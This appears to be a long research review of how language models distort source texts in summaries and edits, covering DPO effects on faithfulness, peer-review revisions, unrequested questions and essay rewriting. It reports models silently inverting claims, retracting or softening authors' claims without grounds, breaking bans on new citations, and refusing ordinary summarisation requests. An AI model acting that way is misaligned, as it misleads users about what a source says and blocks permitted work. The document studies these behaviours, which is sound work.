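The developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have released versions from several stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. A final stage rewards correct answers to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The table shows the FaithGap after each stage, in percentage points.

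| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap grew most at the DPO stage in all four models. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was slightly smaller in the larger Tulu model than in the smaller one, so size alone does not produce the effect.

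DPO also changed how outputs were unfaithful. On safety topics, it raised Tulu 3 70B's share of silent inversions from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues say that DPO "trains away" the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the changes visible, but hedging on these topics rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%.

One suggested reason models alter harmful claims is that the preference data penalise faithful summaries of them. People or models comparing two answers may rate a summary that repeats a false health claim as the worse one, and a model trained on those ratings may then learn to alter such claims more widely.

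To test the role of safety training, they trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B using the Tulu 3 data and method. They used a judge model to find and remove training examples that contained refusals, warnings or other cautious behaviour, then repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of data constant.

Removing the safety examples reduced the overall gap after DPO by only 1.6 points, from 21.8 to 20.2. DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap, down from 12.1 with the examples included. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on the safety topics but fell slightly on facts and mathematics. The models' average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

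Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics. An improvement of 7.5 points suggests that it contributes, but most of the gap in this experiment had another cause. That cause may be that preference training rewards correct-sounding answers in general, which would also explain why models correct false mathematics.

Tests of the Tulu 3 reward model, which scores answers according to the preferences in its training data, give limited support to the idea that the data penalise faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues gave the model pairs of template-written answers, one faithful and one unfaithful. It preferred the faithful answer in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics. It preferred the unfaithful answer only for false factual claims. When they used real outputs instead of templates, the scores on safety topics did not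 differ significantly.

In a more direct experiment, Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of a conflicting document was the preferred answer, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that the choice of preferred answers affects faithfulness, although it does not show that the original pairs caused the whole gap. Part of the remaining gap may come from supervised fine-tuning, which they did not repeat.

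They also found a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that differed between accepted and conflicting claims. Removing it corrected 11 of 12 unfaithful outputs in a set of 30 safety documents. This suggests the model could still produce the faithful summary, but the sample is very small.

### How silent the changes are

Zahraei and colleagues say that models change documents without disclosing it. But their measure also counts refusals, which readers can see, as failures. The table shows how three models responded to conflicting claims on safety topics.

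| Model | Faithful | Refused | Silently inverted | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B after DPO | 36% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 47% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 1% | 15% | 24% |

"Silent" fairly describes Tulu 3, which reported the opposite of the claims in nearly half the documents, but it does not fit Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though Claude has the largest overall gap with the basic prompt. Across all topics, Claude had 313 unfaithful outputs on conflicting claims. The published percentages imply that 182 of these were refusals and at least 58 were appended corrections. In about three quarters of its failures, therefore, a reader would see that the summary was missing or that the output contained a disagreement.

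An appended correction is still a problem, because the reader may not know whether it comes from the document or the model. The same applies to an editorial label such as "falsely".

Hedging is harder to classify. Replacing "confirmed" with "claims" weakens the statement, and a reader who has not seen the document would not notice. But the judge is also instructed to count "according to the document" and "the passage states" as hedging. Those phrases can just show where a claim comes from, and they add no outside information. Counting them as failures seems too strict, especially when someone may read the summary without the original.

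Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With the basic prompt, the models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts. Silent inversion almost disappeared, with two cases in 4,592 outputs. Hedging was the most common failure, but writing "the post claims" is a normal way to report an unsupported statement by a member of the public. The test also included no matching posts with accurate claims, so it cannot show how often the models would have hedged those too.

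### When an instruction to be faithful helps

Zahraei and colleagues tested 15 models with their strict prompt, which bans added knowledge, opinion or judgment. The table shows faithfulness to conflicting claims for eight of them.

| Model | Basic prompt | Strict prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% | +17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% | +13.8 |
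| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | +8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.0% | 93.5% | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.9% | 87.8% | −2.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% | −6.6 |

The median improvement across the 15 models was 8.8 points. Three models clearly got worse with the instruction. Zahraei and colleagues count five, but one of those did not change and another lost only 0.3 points.

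Under the basic prompt, Gemma 3 12B often reported a stereotype as the document stated it and then added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. Under the strict prompt, which bans disclaimers, it stopped adding them but often altered the claim instead, and its faithfulness on stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Gemma 3 27B also used many disclaimers under the basic prompt, but its faithfulness on the same documents rose from 82.6% to 93.6% under the strict prompt.

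The effect of telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to add anything depended on the topic. Its faithfulness to false mathematics rose from 64.3% to 91.3%, probably because the instruction bans the corrections it had been adding. On stereotypes, its faithfulness rose only from 25.2% to 39.7%. Most of its failures there had been refusals, which an instruction against additions doesn't address.

### When a model should decline to repeat a claim

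Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where someone asks what a document contains. They accept that a model should intervene if someone asks whether to drink bleach. This distinction is useful, but people can make the same summary request for different reasons. A content moderator may need to know that a document presents a racist stereotype as a scientific finding, while someone else may want a short version to post online.

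Silently reversing a claim misleads the moderator, whereas refusing to summarise the document only means they have to read it themselves. If a leaflet tells parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs and the summary says "on their backs", a health worker checking the leaflet may approve it, because the summary has replaced the dangerous advice they need to find with safe advice.

The same reasoning usually favours a faithful report with a separate disclaimer over a refusal, since the reader learns both what the document says and why it may be wrong. If the user has banned disclaimers, the model can attribute the claim to the document without commenting on it. Refusing may still be reasonable when a short summary would itself be useful as propaganda, but the model should refuse openly so that the user can read the source or ask someone else.

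Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals were close to this narrower policy. It faithfully summarised 87.5% of the documents with health or science misinformation, and at least 167 of its 180 refusals on safety topics involved stereotypes. Whether it should have refused the stereotype documents is debatable, but it did not refuse every document it had learned was false.

### Revising a paper for its critics

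A model may also weaken a claim it has no particular reason to think is false. Liao and colleagues asked 12 models to revise each of 77 paragraphs "so that it holds up under peer review". The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release. With each paragraph, they gave the models only a sentence about where in the paper it came from.

This request is looser than one for a paraphrase, because it invites changes to the argument. But the paragraph gives the model no evidence for a new doubt about the results. Liao and colleagues use "defensive writing" to mean narrowing or questioning a claim without support in the supplied material.

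They count three kinds of ungrounded qualification. In a revision of the magnesium trial, these could be:

- a statement of what the results do not show, such as "these results do not establish that magnesium improves sleep"
- a new doubt, such as "the groups may have differed in their caffeine intake"
- a vague limit on a claim, such as "in the evaluated setting"

A sentence saying that total sleep time did not differ would not count, because the source text reports it. The rate is:

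*Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words* = 100 × sentences with an ungrounded qualification ÷ total words

A 200-word revision with two such sentences would therefore score 1.0. A judge model labelled the sentences with their authorship hidden. When Liao and colleagues inserted sentences of known types into the original paragraphs, the judge detected 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

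They also tracked what happened to each of the authors' 482 claims. A claim was "softened" if the revision made it more tentative or limited it to the tested conditions, and "retracted" if the revision said it was false, unproven or true only in a narrower form. The table shows the results for seven of the models, along with the ungrounded qualifications from a separate request for polishing.

| Model | Qualifications per 100 words, polishing | Qualifications per 100 words, peer review | Claims softened, peer review | Claims retracted, peer review |
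|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The original paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, and polishing added almost none. With the peer-review prompt, newer GPT models added more ungrounded qualifications than older ones, and GPT-6 Astra added far more than any other model. It retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. The newer GPT models also ran with a high level of reasoning, so the difference between versions may not be due to the version alone.

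Polishing can be harmful in other kinds of writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that heavy use of AI shifted essays from taking a side to being neutral. But the writers let the model produce much of the text, so the result does not show how it would edit an argument that was already written.

### Which requests trigger the changes

Liao and colleagues then tried different prompts, telling the models not to add results, numbers or citations that were not in the paragraph. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra handled the authors' claims.

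| Request | Softened | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State claims as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% |

The request for scientific accuracy had almost the same effect as the peer-review request, although it did not refer to reviewers. The ban on new results did not prevent this, because a statement like "the data do not establish this" contains no new result. Asking for accuracy made claims narrower here, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that their accuracy prompt made summaries broader. The models and tasks differ, but together the results show that asking for accuracy does not reliably keep a claim at its original strength.

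GPT-6 Astra also added qualifications when there was no paragraph to revise. Liao and colleagues gave the models lists of each paper's methods and results and asked them to write new paragraphs. The prompt did not mention peer review, but every discussion paragraph by GPT-6 Astra contained at least one ungrounded qualification.

### Three rounds of criticism and revision

In another experiment, the model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would and then revised it to address them. It repeated this twice, each time starting from its latest version. The revision prompt stated that no new experiments were possible and banned new results, analyses and citations. Liao and colleagues compared every version with the authors' original. The table shows the share of the authors' claims that each version retracted.

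| Model | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 21.4% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.6% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol retracted very few claims in a single revision, but many after reviewing the text themselves. In one case, the original text said that a network "has better stability properties", and the revision said "we therefore do not claim" that it does.

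By the third round, 24% to 30% of the claims had disappeared from the text, compared with 7% to 9% after one round. A missing claim does not count as retracted, so the lower figures in the third round do not mean that the models restored the original claims. The paragraphs had also grown to two or three times their original length. All four models had more ungrounded qualifications per paragraph after three rounds than after one.

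Some of this follows from the design, since the model had to respond to criticisms that the original paragraph did not contain. The difference between models is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications but retracted far fewer claims. In later rounds, however, it sometimes added citations to work published after the paper, despite the ban. When Liao and colleagues asked three of the models only to polish the text in each round, retractions stayed at or below 0.6%.

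### Whether the authors had overstated their claims

A model that retracts a claim may be right to do so. To check this, Liao and colleagues had two PhD students compare GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. The sample came from revisions written to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and included all 46 claims that the judge model had marked as retracted, plus 12 others.

The two students agreed that the revision had changed 48 of these 58 claims. Both considered 28 of the changes justified and 10 unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both found overstated or contradicted by the paper were justified. All four changes to claims that both found supported were unnecessary.

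One unnecessary change was to a paper's claim that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify research more than other summaries do. The paper's readability scores confirmed the claim, but GPT-6 Astra replaced it with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The model's input did not include the scores or indicate that they existed.

The model could not have checked the justified changes against the full paper either, though they made the text more accurate about the research. An author may welcome such a correction, but someone who asked for a summary of what the authors claim would still get the wrong answer, because the authors did make the stronger claim.

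The students called fewer changes retractions than the judge model did. They agreed on 18, and at least one of them identified 28. The main test's figure of 7.9% may therefore include some claims that people would call softened rather than retracted. Other judge models found more retractions than the main one, so the exact rate is uncertain, but all of them ranked GPT-6 Astra highest.

The added qualifications were less worthwhile than the retractions. The students checked 60 qualifications, including 36 by GPT-6 Astra. They agreed that 36 of the 60 added no information for a careful reader, 16 were justified and three were wrong.

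### Who prefers the cautious version

Two judge models gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's concerns than to polished versions of the same paragraphs. For GPT-6 Astra, the average difference was 1.22 points on a 10-point scale. When Liao and colleagues then removed only the ungrounded qualifications from revisions by four models, the average score fell by 0.82 points. Part of this drop may be due to the shorter text, since scores fell further when they removed more words.

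Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's versions reacted differently. They rated the polished paragraphs 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading and the revisions 5.05. Their rating of how certain the authors seemed fell from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5. Four people are too few to represent readers in general, but their ratings are a reason not to treat the judge models' scores as a measure of what readers want.

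If developers use judge models with similar preferences to choose the better of two answers, training on those choices could teach a model to add caveats that most readers do not need. Liao and colleagues did not have access to details of the GPT models' training, so they could not determine whether this happened.

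## Unrequested questions, comments and rewriting

A summary can report every claim at its original strength and still contain things the user did not ask for. The table shows how this could happen with the invented magnesium trial.

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Introduction | "Here is a clear and balanced summary of the trial:" |
| Comment | "This was a small trial, so the result is preliminary." |
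| Advice | "Speak to a doctor before taking magnesium." |
| Offer | "I can also turn this into a leaflet for patients." |
| Rewriting | Asked only to correct the spelling, the model changes "Six people taking the supplement reported stomach upset" to "Stomach upset affected six people in the supplement group" |

The comment adds the judgement that the trial is small, whereas the source text gives the number of participants without calling the trial small. The introduction and the offer make no claim about magnesium.

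How much an addition matters depends partly on where the output goes. A person using a chatbot can ignore an offer to write a leaflet, but a hospital program that copies each summary into a patient's record will copy the offer too.

### Three kinds of question

Questions at the end of a summary look alike, but they can do quite different things.

| Kind | Example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
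| Clarifying question | "Should the summary include side effects?" | What the user wants |
| Invitation | "Would you like a shorter version?" | What the model could do next |
| Content question | "Why does magnesium improve sleep quality?" | The subject of the source text |

A clarifying question is useful when the request could mean several things. If the user has already asked for a two-sentence summary of a trial that adds nothing to the source, a question only delays the summary. An invitation to continue the conversation doesn't change the account of the trial, but it does break an instruction to return only the summary.

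The content question in the table assumes that magnesium improves sleep quality. The source text reports that people fell asleep sooner and that total sleep time did not differ, but it does not mention sleep quality. A reader could conclude that the trial found an improvement in quality, although the model never wrote this.

One way to detect this is to turn the question into the statement it assumes, "Magnesium improves sleep quality", and check that statement against the source text. This would miss some content questions, such as "Would a higher dose work better?" That question assumes little more than that the supplement had some effect, which the text supports. But the text never mentions the dose, so a checker would also have to look for new topics.

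The grammatical form of a question doesn't reliably show what kind of question it is. For example, "Would you like me to explain why magnesium improves sleep quality?" is worded as an invitation, but it contains the same unsupported assumption as the content question, that magnesium improves sleep quality.

### Simple and complex reflections

Counsellors make a similar distinction in reflective listening. A simple reflection restates what the client said, while a complex reflection adds a feeling or meaning the counsellor has inferred.

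If a client says, "I've taken magnesium for a month and I still lie awake," a simple reflection would be "You're still lying awake after a month of magnesium." A complex one would be "You're losing hope that anything will help."

A complex reflection, which adds inferred meaning to what a client said, may be good counselling because the client can correct it immediately. When a model paraphrases a written text, the author is usually not there to correct it. A user who has told the model to add nothing has also ruled out such inferences, even perceptive ones. The distinction between simple and complex reflections can be used to label paraphrases, but it does not show how often models add inferred meaning.

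### What researchers have counted

The main tests that instruct models to use only the source text do not measure how often models ask unrequested questions. Under the rules used by Mohammadi or by Zahraei and colleagues, for example, a model could end every output with "Would you like a shorter version?" without penalty.

To fill this gap, researchers could give models the same source texts with and without the source-only instruction and count the three kinds of question separately. A combined count would be hard to interpret, because a model might stop offering shorter versions but still ask questions that contain unsupported assumptions.

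*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) counts questions, but in a planning task where a robot's plan may not match a person's goals. Mistral-Small-24B asked an average of six questions, Qwen3.5-27B four and Gemma-4-26B two. Most questions were about how the plan fitted the person's goals. Fewer than 20% of Qwen's questions only clarified the goals.

Questions are useful in that task because the model needs to find out what the person wants, so the counts do not measure how often models ask unrequested questions. They do show that models of broadly similar size can differ threefold on the same task. A rate measured on one model may therefore not apply to another.

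Other researchers treat some unrequested offers as "dark patterns", a term from interface design for features that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive such patterns, calls one of them "interaction padding". In its example, a model asks a software engineer who is debugging a function, "Would you like me to rewrite the full function for you?" The "sneaking" category in *DarkBench* (2025) covers rephrasing that departs from the user's original intent.

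These names imply manipulation, which is hard to establish from a single output. The engineer may want the function rewritten, in which case the offer saves them from asking. The offer is more likely to be padding if it appears after every answer, whether or not anything useful is left to do.

### Answering more than the request

A model can also exceed a request by including material from the source text that the user didn't ask for. If someone asks only how many people took part in the magnesium trial, a sentence about stomach upset is faithful to the source but unrequested.

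*InstructSum* (Nishida, Nishida and Saito, 2026) presents a benchmark for summarising texts according to instructions. It has 3,309 types of instruction and pairs each source text with several of them, so researchers can see whether a model changes the content of its summary when the request changes. Nishida and colleagues tested six families of models and report that models give "polite and helpful responses with irrelevant information" and fail to keep the summary concise.

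The dataset appears to come from a Japanese paper by Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2023), which has the same name and number of instructions. They grouped the opening sections of similar Wikipedia articles, such as those on climate change in different US states. Paid workers then wrote five instructions for each group, describing what its openings had in common. The researchers built requests by adding one instruction at a time, from the first alone to all five. The rest of each article served as the source text.

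In one example, a model that the researchers had trained on their dataset was instructed to say what kind of camera the Fujifilm X-T2 is. It replied with one sentence calling it a mirrorless digital camera. When it was also instructed to give the announcement date and a feature, it gave the date and several features. It also added two details that may be useful but were not requested, the name of the camera's predecessor and the fact that buyers could get the camera with or without a lens.

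The 2023 paper scores summaries by their overlap with a reference summary made from the relevant sentences of the Wikipedia opening. One measure, BLEU-4, checks how many of the output's words and short phrases also appear in the reference, so unrequested material usually lowers the score. A 780-million-parameter version of FLAN-T5, an older Google model, scored 16.4 after training with the instructions and 11.1 after training without them. The model trained without instructions produced summaries of about average length whatever the request.

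Overlap is a rough measure of unrequested content, because different wording also lowers the score. The references are also whole Wikipedia sentences, which can themselves contain unrequested details. For example, the sentence that says what kind of camera the X-T2 is also gives the announcement date, so a model that was asked only about the kind of camera, and answered only that, could score lower for omitting the date.

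A judge model can avoid the problem of wording by comparing the meaning of summaries. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) combines the source article and the user's requirements into one long instruction and tests whether judge models can pick the better of two summaries. Like other pairwise comparisons, this ranks the summaries but does not measure how much unrequested content they contain.

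### Rewriting an essay instead of correcting it

When a model edits a person's writing, unrequested changes can alter the argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues, includes an experiment on 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised the essay.

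Abdulhai and colleagues gave the students' first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku so they could compare each model's revision with the one the student had made without a language model. They used five requests, with and without the expert's feedback in the prompt.

| Name of the request | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
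| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | Finish an essay, given that the text is only its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth |

The paper describes the minimal request as asking only for necessary corrections, but the prompt asks for a rewrite, so a model that replaces most of the sentences has followed the prompt. The grammar request is much closer to asking for a correction, though it does not forbid other changes.

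In one grammar edit, Claude 3.5 Haiku made serious changes to a student's argument that did not correct the grammar. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows, and dropped the word "perhaps". It also added a claim that the tension caused by the transition will last until production costs fall.

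### Measuring how far an essay moves

Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to measure changes across all the essays. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar content should end up close together. The researchers then drew the essays on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of positions varies most. An arrow from the first draft to the revision shows how far the essay moved and in which direction.

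The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' general revisions moved essays further and mostly in the same direction, towards a part of the map where no student's essay had been. In one version of this comparison, the students and the models both had the expert's feedback, which makes it the fairest test in the experiment.

Comparing word frequencies gives a similar result. Abdulhai and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use each word at the same rate and rises as the rates diverge. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 for the students' revisions and averaged 0.48 for Claude's general revisions with feedback. GPT-5 mini's changes were larger. The "minimal" request, with the same feedback, produced averages of 0.57 to 0.62. It therefore led to more new wording than Claude's general revision did, as one would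 expect from a prompt that says "rewrite".

A smaller change is not always a better edit. One student's revised essay still contains the phrase "encountered of one these distracted drivers", an error that GPT-5 mini's grammar edit fixed. The students' choices in revising may reflect limited time or skill as well as care for their original meaning.

The embedding measure's main weakness is that distance does not show which claim changed. In the magnesium text, changing "did not differ" to "differed" reverses a finding, but it might move the embedding less than a harmless rewording of the whole paragraph. Claude reversed the student's comparison by changing only a few words. The two-dimensional map also discards most of the information in the embedding, so it can miss some changes.

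Changes in style could account for part of the movement in a common direction. In the models' general revisions, pronouns fell by 40% to 60% and adjectives rose by 57% to 90%, while the students' revisions usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional words, both positive (up 37% to 54%) and negative (up 24% to 38%). Removing "I" from a personal essay changes its voice and may remove the experience its argument is based on, but doesn't necessarily change its conclusion.

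Abdulhai and colleagues say that the edits reorient the essays towards support for self-driving cars. One essay in their appendix, which opposes the cars, is an exception, because all five of GPT-5 mini's versions remain sceptical. Even the grammar edit still calls the cars "more of a hindrance than a help". But the rewrite at a similar length softens the ending, so that the cars "present serious trade-offs". A count of the claims that each edit kept, softened or reversed, like the one Liao and colleagues made for research papers, would show how common each outcome is.

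### Grammar edits with and without feedback

According to the paper's abstract, models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. This claim refers to prompts that also contained expert feedback on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice. These prompts gave the model conflicting directions. If the feedback recommends more evidence, a model that adds some may be following that recommendation.

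The size of the shift depends heavily on whether the feedback was there. Using one of Google's embedding models, Abdulhai and colleagues measured these shifts after the grammar request:

| Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |

The feedback roughly tripled the distance. Claude 3.5 Haiku's shift without feedback was 0.010. The paper includes feedback partly because it should limit how much models make essays alike, but with the grammar request, feedback was associated with larger changes.

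The published examples need the same caution. In an essay supporting self-driving cars, GPT-5 mini's grammar edit adds new worries about hacking and job losses. The student's own revision also adds opponents' fears, though these are about malfunctions. The expert may have asked for opposing views, and the model may have been following that advice. Even so, a user who had asked for help with grammar would have to find the new arguments and remove them.

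The shifts without feedback are better evidence of what a plain request to fix grammar does, and they are small compared with those from a rewrite. Measured with a second embedding model, MiniLM, essays shifted by 0.039 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to fix grammar and by 0.051 when GPT-5 mini was. They shifted by 0.24 to 0.35 when the same models were asked to rewrite them at a similar length. Asking specifically for grammar fixes therefore seems to limit the models' changes considerably.

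It is still unclear how many of the grammar edits changed a claim. A shift of 0.013 has no intuitive meaning, and the students' revisions cannot serve as a baseline because nobody asked the students to fix only the grammar. A better baseline would be essays in which a human copy-editor had corrected every error and changed nothing else.

Like Peters and Chin-Yee, Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that preference training is the cause but do not test this. They compare the result to clickbait, because the models may produce text that persuades most readers instead of what a particular writer wants.

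### What developers ask of their models

Some additions may be intentional. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, included the rules "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping". As worded, these rules leave unclear whether a model asked to correct grammar may also improve a weak argument.

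OpenAI was also preparing a setting for software developers that separated conversation from other uses. It would be on by default, and a model would then write in a talkative style and ask clarifying questions. With the setting off, the model would return only the requested content. A closing question that is normal in a chat could therefore be a fault in a program that needs only the summary.

Developers give considerable weight to the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent, says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Such documents can help to show whether an unrequested question departs from the developer's intentions,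 but they do not show how often models behave as described.

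## Shifts of emphasis and drift over repeated turns

A summary can mislead even if the source text supports every claim in it. The invented summary that opens with stomach upset, for example, could make a reader think that the magnesium trial was mainly about side effects. A model can shift emphasis like this in a single summary, and the shift can build up, along with other errors, when a model rewrites its own output or a conversation gets longer.

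### How to measure emphasis

After describing the magnesium trial, the source text makes four points. The table shows where each one appears in two of the summaries.

| Point in the source text | Acceptable summary | Summary with shifted emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| The magnesium group fell asleep 9 minutes sooner | First | Third |
| Total sleep time did not differ | Left out | Second |
| Six people reported stomach upset | Left out | First |
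| The supplement may help some patients | Second | Left out |

Coverage is the share of the source's points that a summary includes. The acceptable summary covers 50% and the other covers 75%, so a test that measured only coverage would give the acceptable summary the lower score.

Researchers can also record which part of the source text each summary sentence comes from. This reveals little for a single text, because writers often put important points at the beginning or end. But if a model still favours the same positions after researchers shuffle the material, position itself is influencing the summary.

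Another approach is to compare the summary with what readers consider important. Suppose ten readers each choose the two points that a short summary most needs. Nine choose the 9 minutes, six the researchers' conclusion, four the unchanged sleep time and one the stomach upset. A summary's score could be the total votes for the points it includes, divided by the highest total possible for that number of points. The acceptable summary scores 15 ÷ 15 = 100% and the other 14 ÷ 19 = 74%. This score ranks the two summaries correctly, but it depends on who the readers are and still doesn't account for the order of the points.

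None of these measures detects a change of framing. "Only 9 minutes sooner" and "a full 9 minutes sooner" report the same result but suggest opposite judgements of it. Counting positive and negative words is a crude way to find such changes. When both kinds become more common, as in the revised student essays studied by Abdulhai and colleagues, the count does not show which side the new version favours. Those counts also come from essays, so they do not show how often framing changes in summaries.

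### Position in a long source text

Language models often make less use of the middle of a long text than of its beginning and end. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, cite earlier studies that found this in summaries, then ask whether the sentences models do write about the middle are less faithful.

One study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on sets of documents or on single papers split into sections. Most source texts had five parts. The detector MiniCheck compared each summary sentence with each part of its source.

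Averaging those scores would confuse faithfulness with coverage. If each of a summary's five sentences accurately reports a different document, each document supports only one of the five. Every document would then score 20%, although the summary contains no mistakes. Wan and colleagues therefore matched each sentence to the document that supported it best and used only that score.

On four of the datasets, summaries were usually less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. The two Mixtral models favoured the beginning more strongly. In another test with 100 documents per summary, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also did worse on the middle documents, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on them.

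Faithfulness could dip in the middle because the middle sections of a paper are harder to summarise. To test this, the researchers rearranged the documents for GPT-4o, placing the most important ones (those most similar to a reference summary) first, in the middle or last. The table shows the faithfulness scores.

| Source texts | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
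|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Short scientific documents | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The paper concludes that summaries are generally most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the important ones come first. The table supports this for only two of the five datasets. For scientific and medical papers, putting the important documents in the middle worked best, although the differences are small. For sets of 100 documents, putting them at the end beat putting them at the beginning by 22 points. In the table's last three rows, the original order was random, and it still beat putting the important documents first. Position clearly affects GPT-4o's summaries, but no single position is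 always the worst.

The effect may depend on length. When Wan and colleagues added the sections of scientific and medical papers one at a time, faithfulness first fell and then rose. They suggest that, beyond a certain length, models concentrate on the most recent material.

These results concern models from 2024 and earlier. The method also deliberately removes differences in coverage, so the U-shape does not show how much space each document got in the summary.

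### Attempts to correct the balance

Telling a model which documents to focus on helps only partly. When Wan and colleagues added "focus on the documents in the middle" to GPT-4o's prompt, its summaries became more faithful to those documents on two of five datasets. On medical papers, telling it to focus on the top documents improved faithfulness to the middle ones more than telling it to focus on the middle did.

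Three other procedures all produced less faithful summaries than the original prompt. In the first, the model summarised each document separately and then merged the summaries. In the second, it summarised the first document and updated the summary as it read each of the others. In the third, it summarised the documents in every possible order and combined the results.

Updating the summary one document at a time had an especially clear effect on emphasis. On three datasets, some documents had no sentence in the final summary. The model tended either to keep its existing summary, which covered the first document, or to switch to the last one. At each step, it had only the current summary and the next document, so it could not recover a point it had dropped.

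### What a second rewrite cannot recover

The same limit applies whenever a model rewrites its own output without the source text. If the first pass changes "may help some patients" to "helps some patients", nothing in the input to the second pass shows that the source text contained "may". In Belem and colleagues' chains of five paraphrases, which were made this way, more and more X-ray sentences became too certain.

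Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, describe repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states here are sentences. Let *P* contain the probability that the model will rewrite any given sentence as any other. Let *X* and *Y* be two probability distributions over sentences, such as the possible rewrites of two different source sentences after a few passes. One more pass turns them into *XP* and *YP*, and

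*D*(*XP* ‖ *YP*) ≤ *D*(*X* ‖ *Y*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and rises as they become easier to tell apart. Another pass can therefore make the rewrites of the two source sentences harder to tell apart, but never easier. If "may help" and "helps" have both turned into "helps", a reader cannot tell from any later rewrite which source sentence had the hedge.

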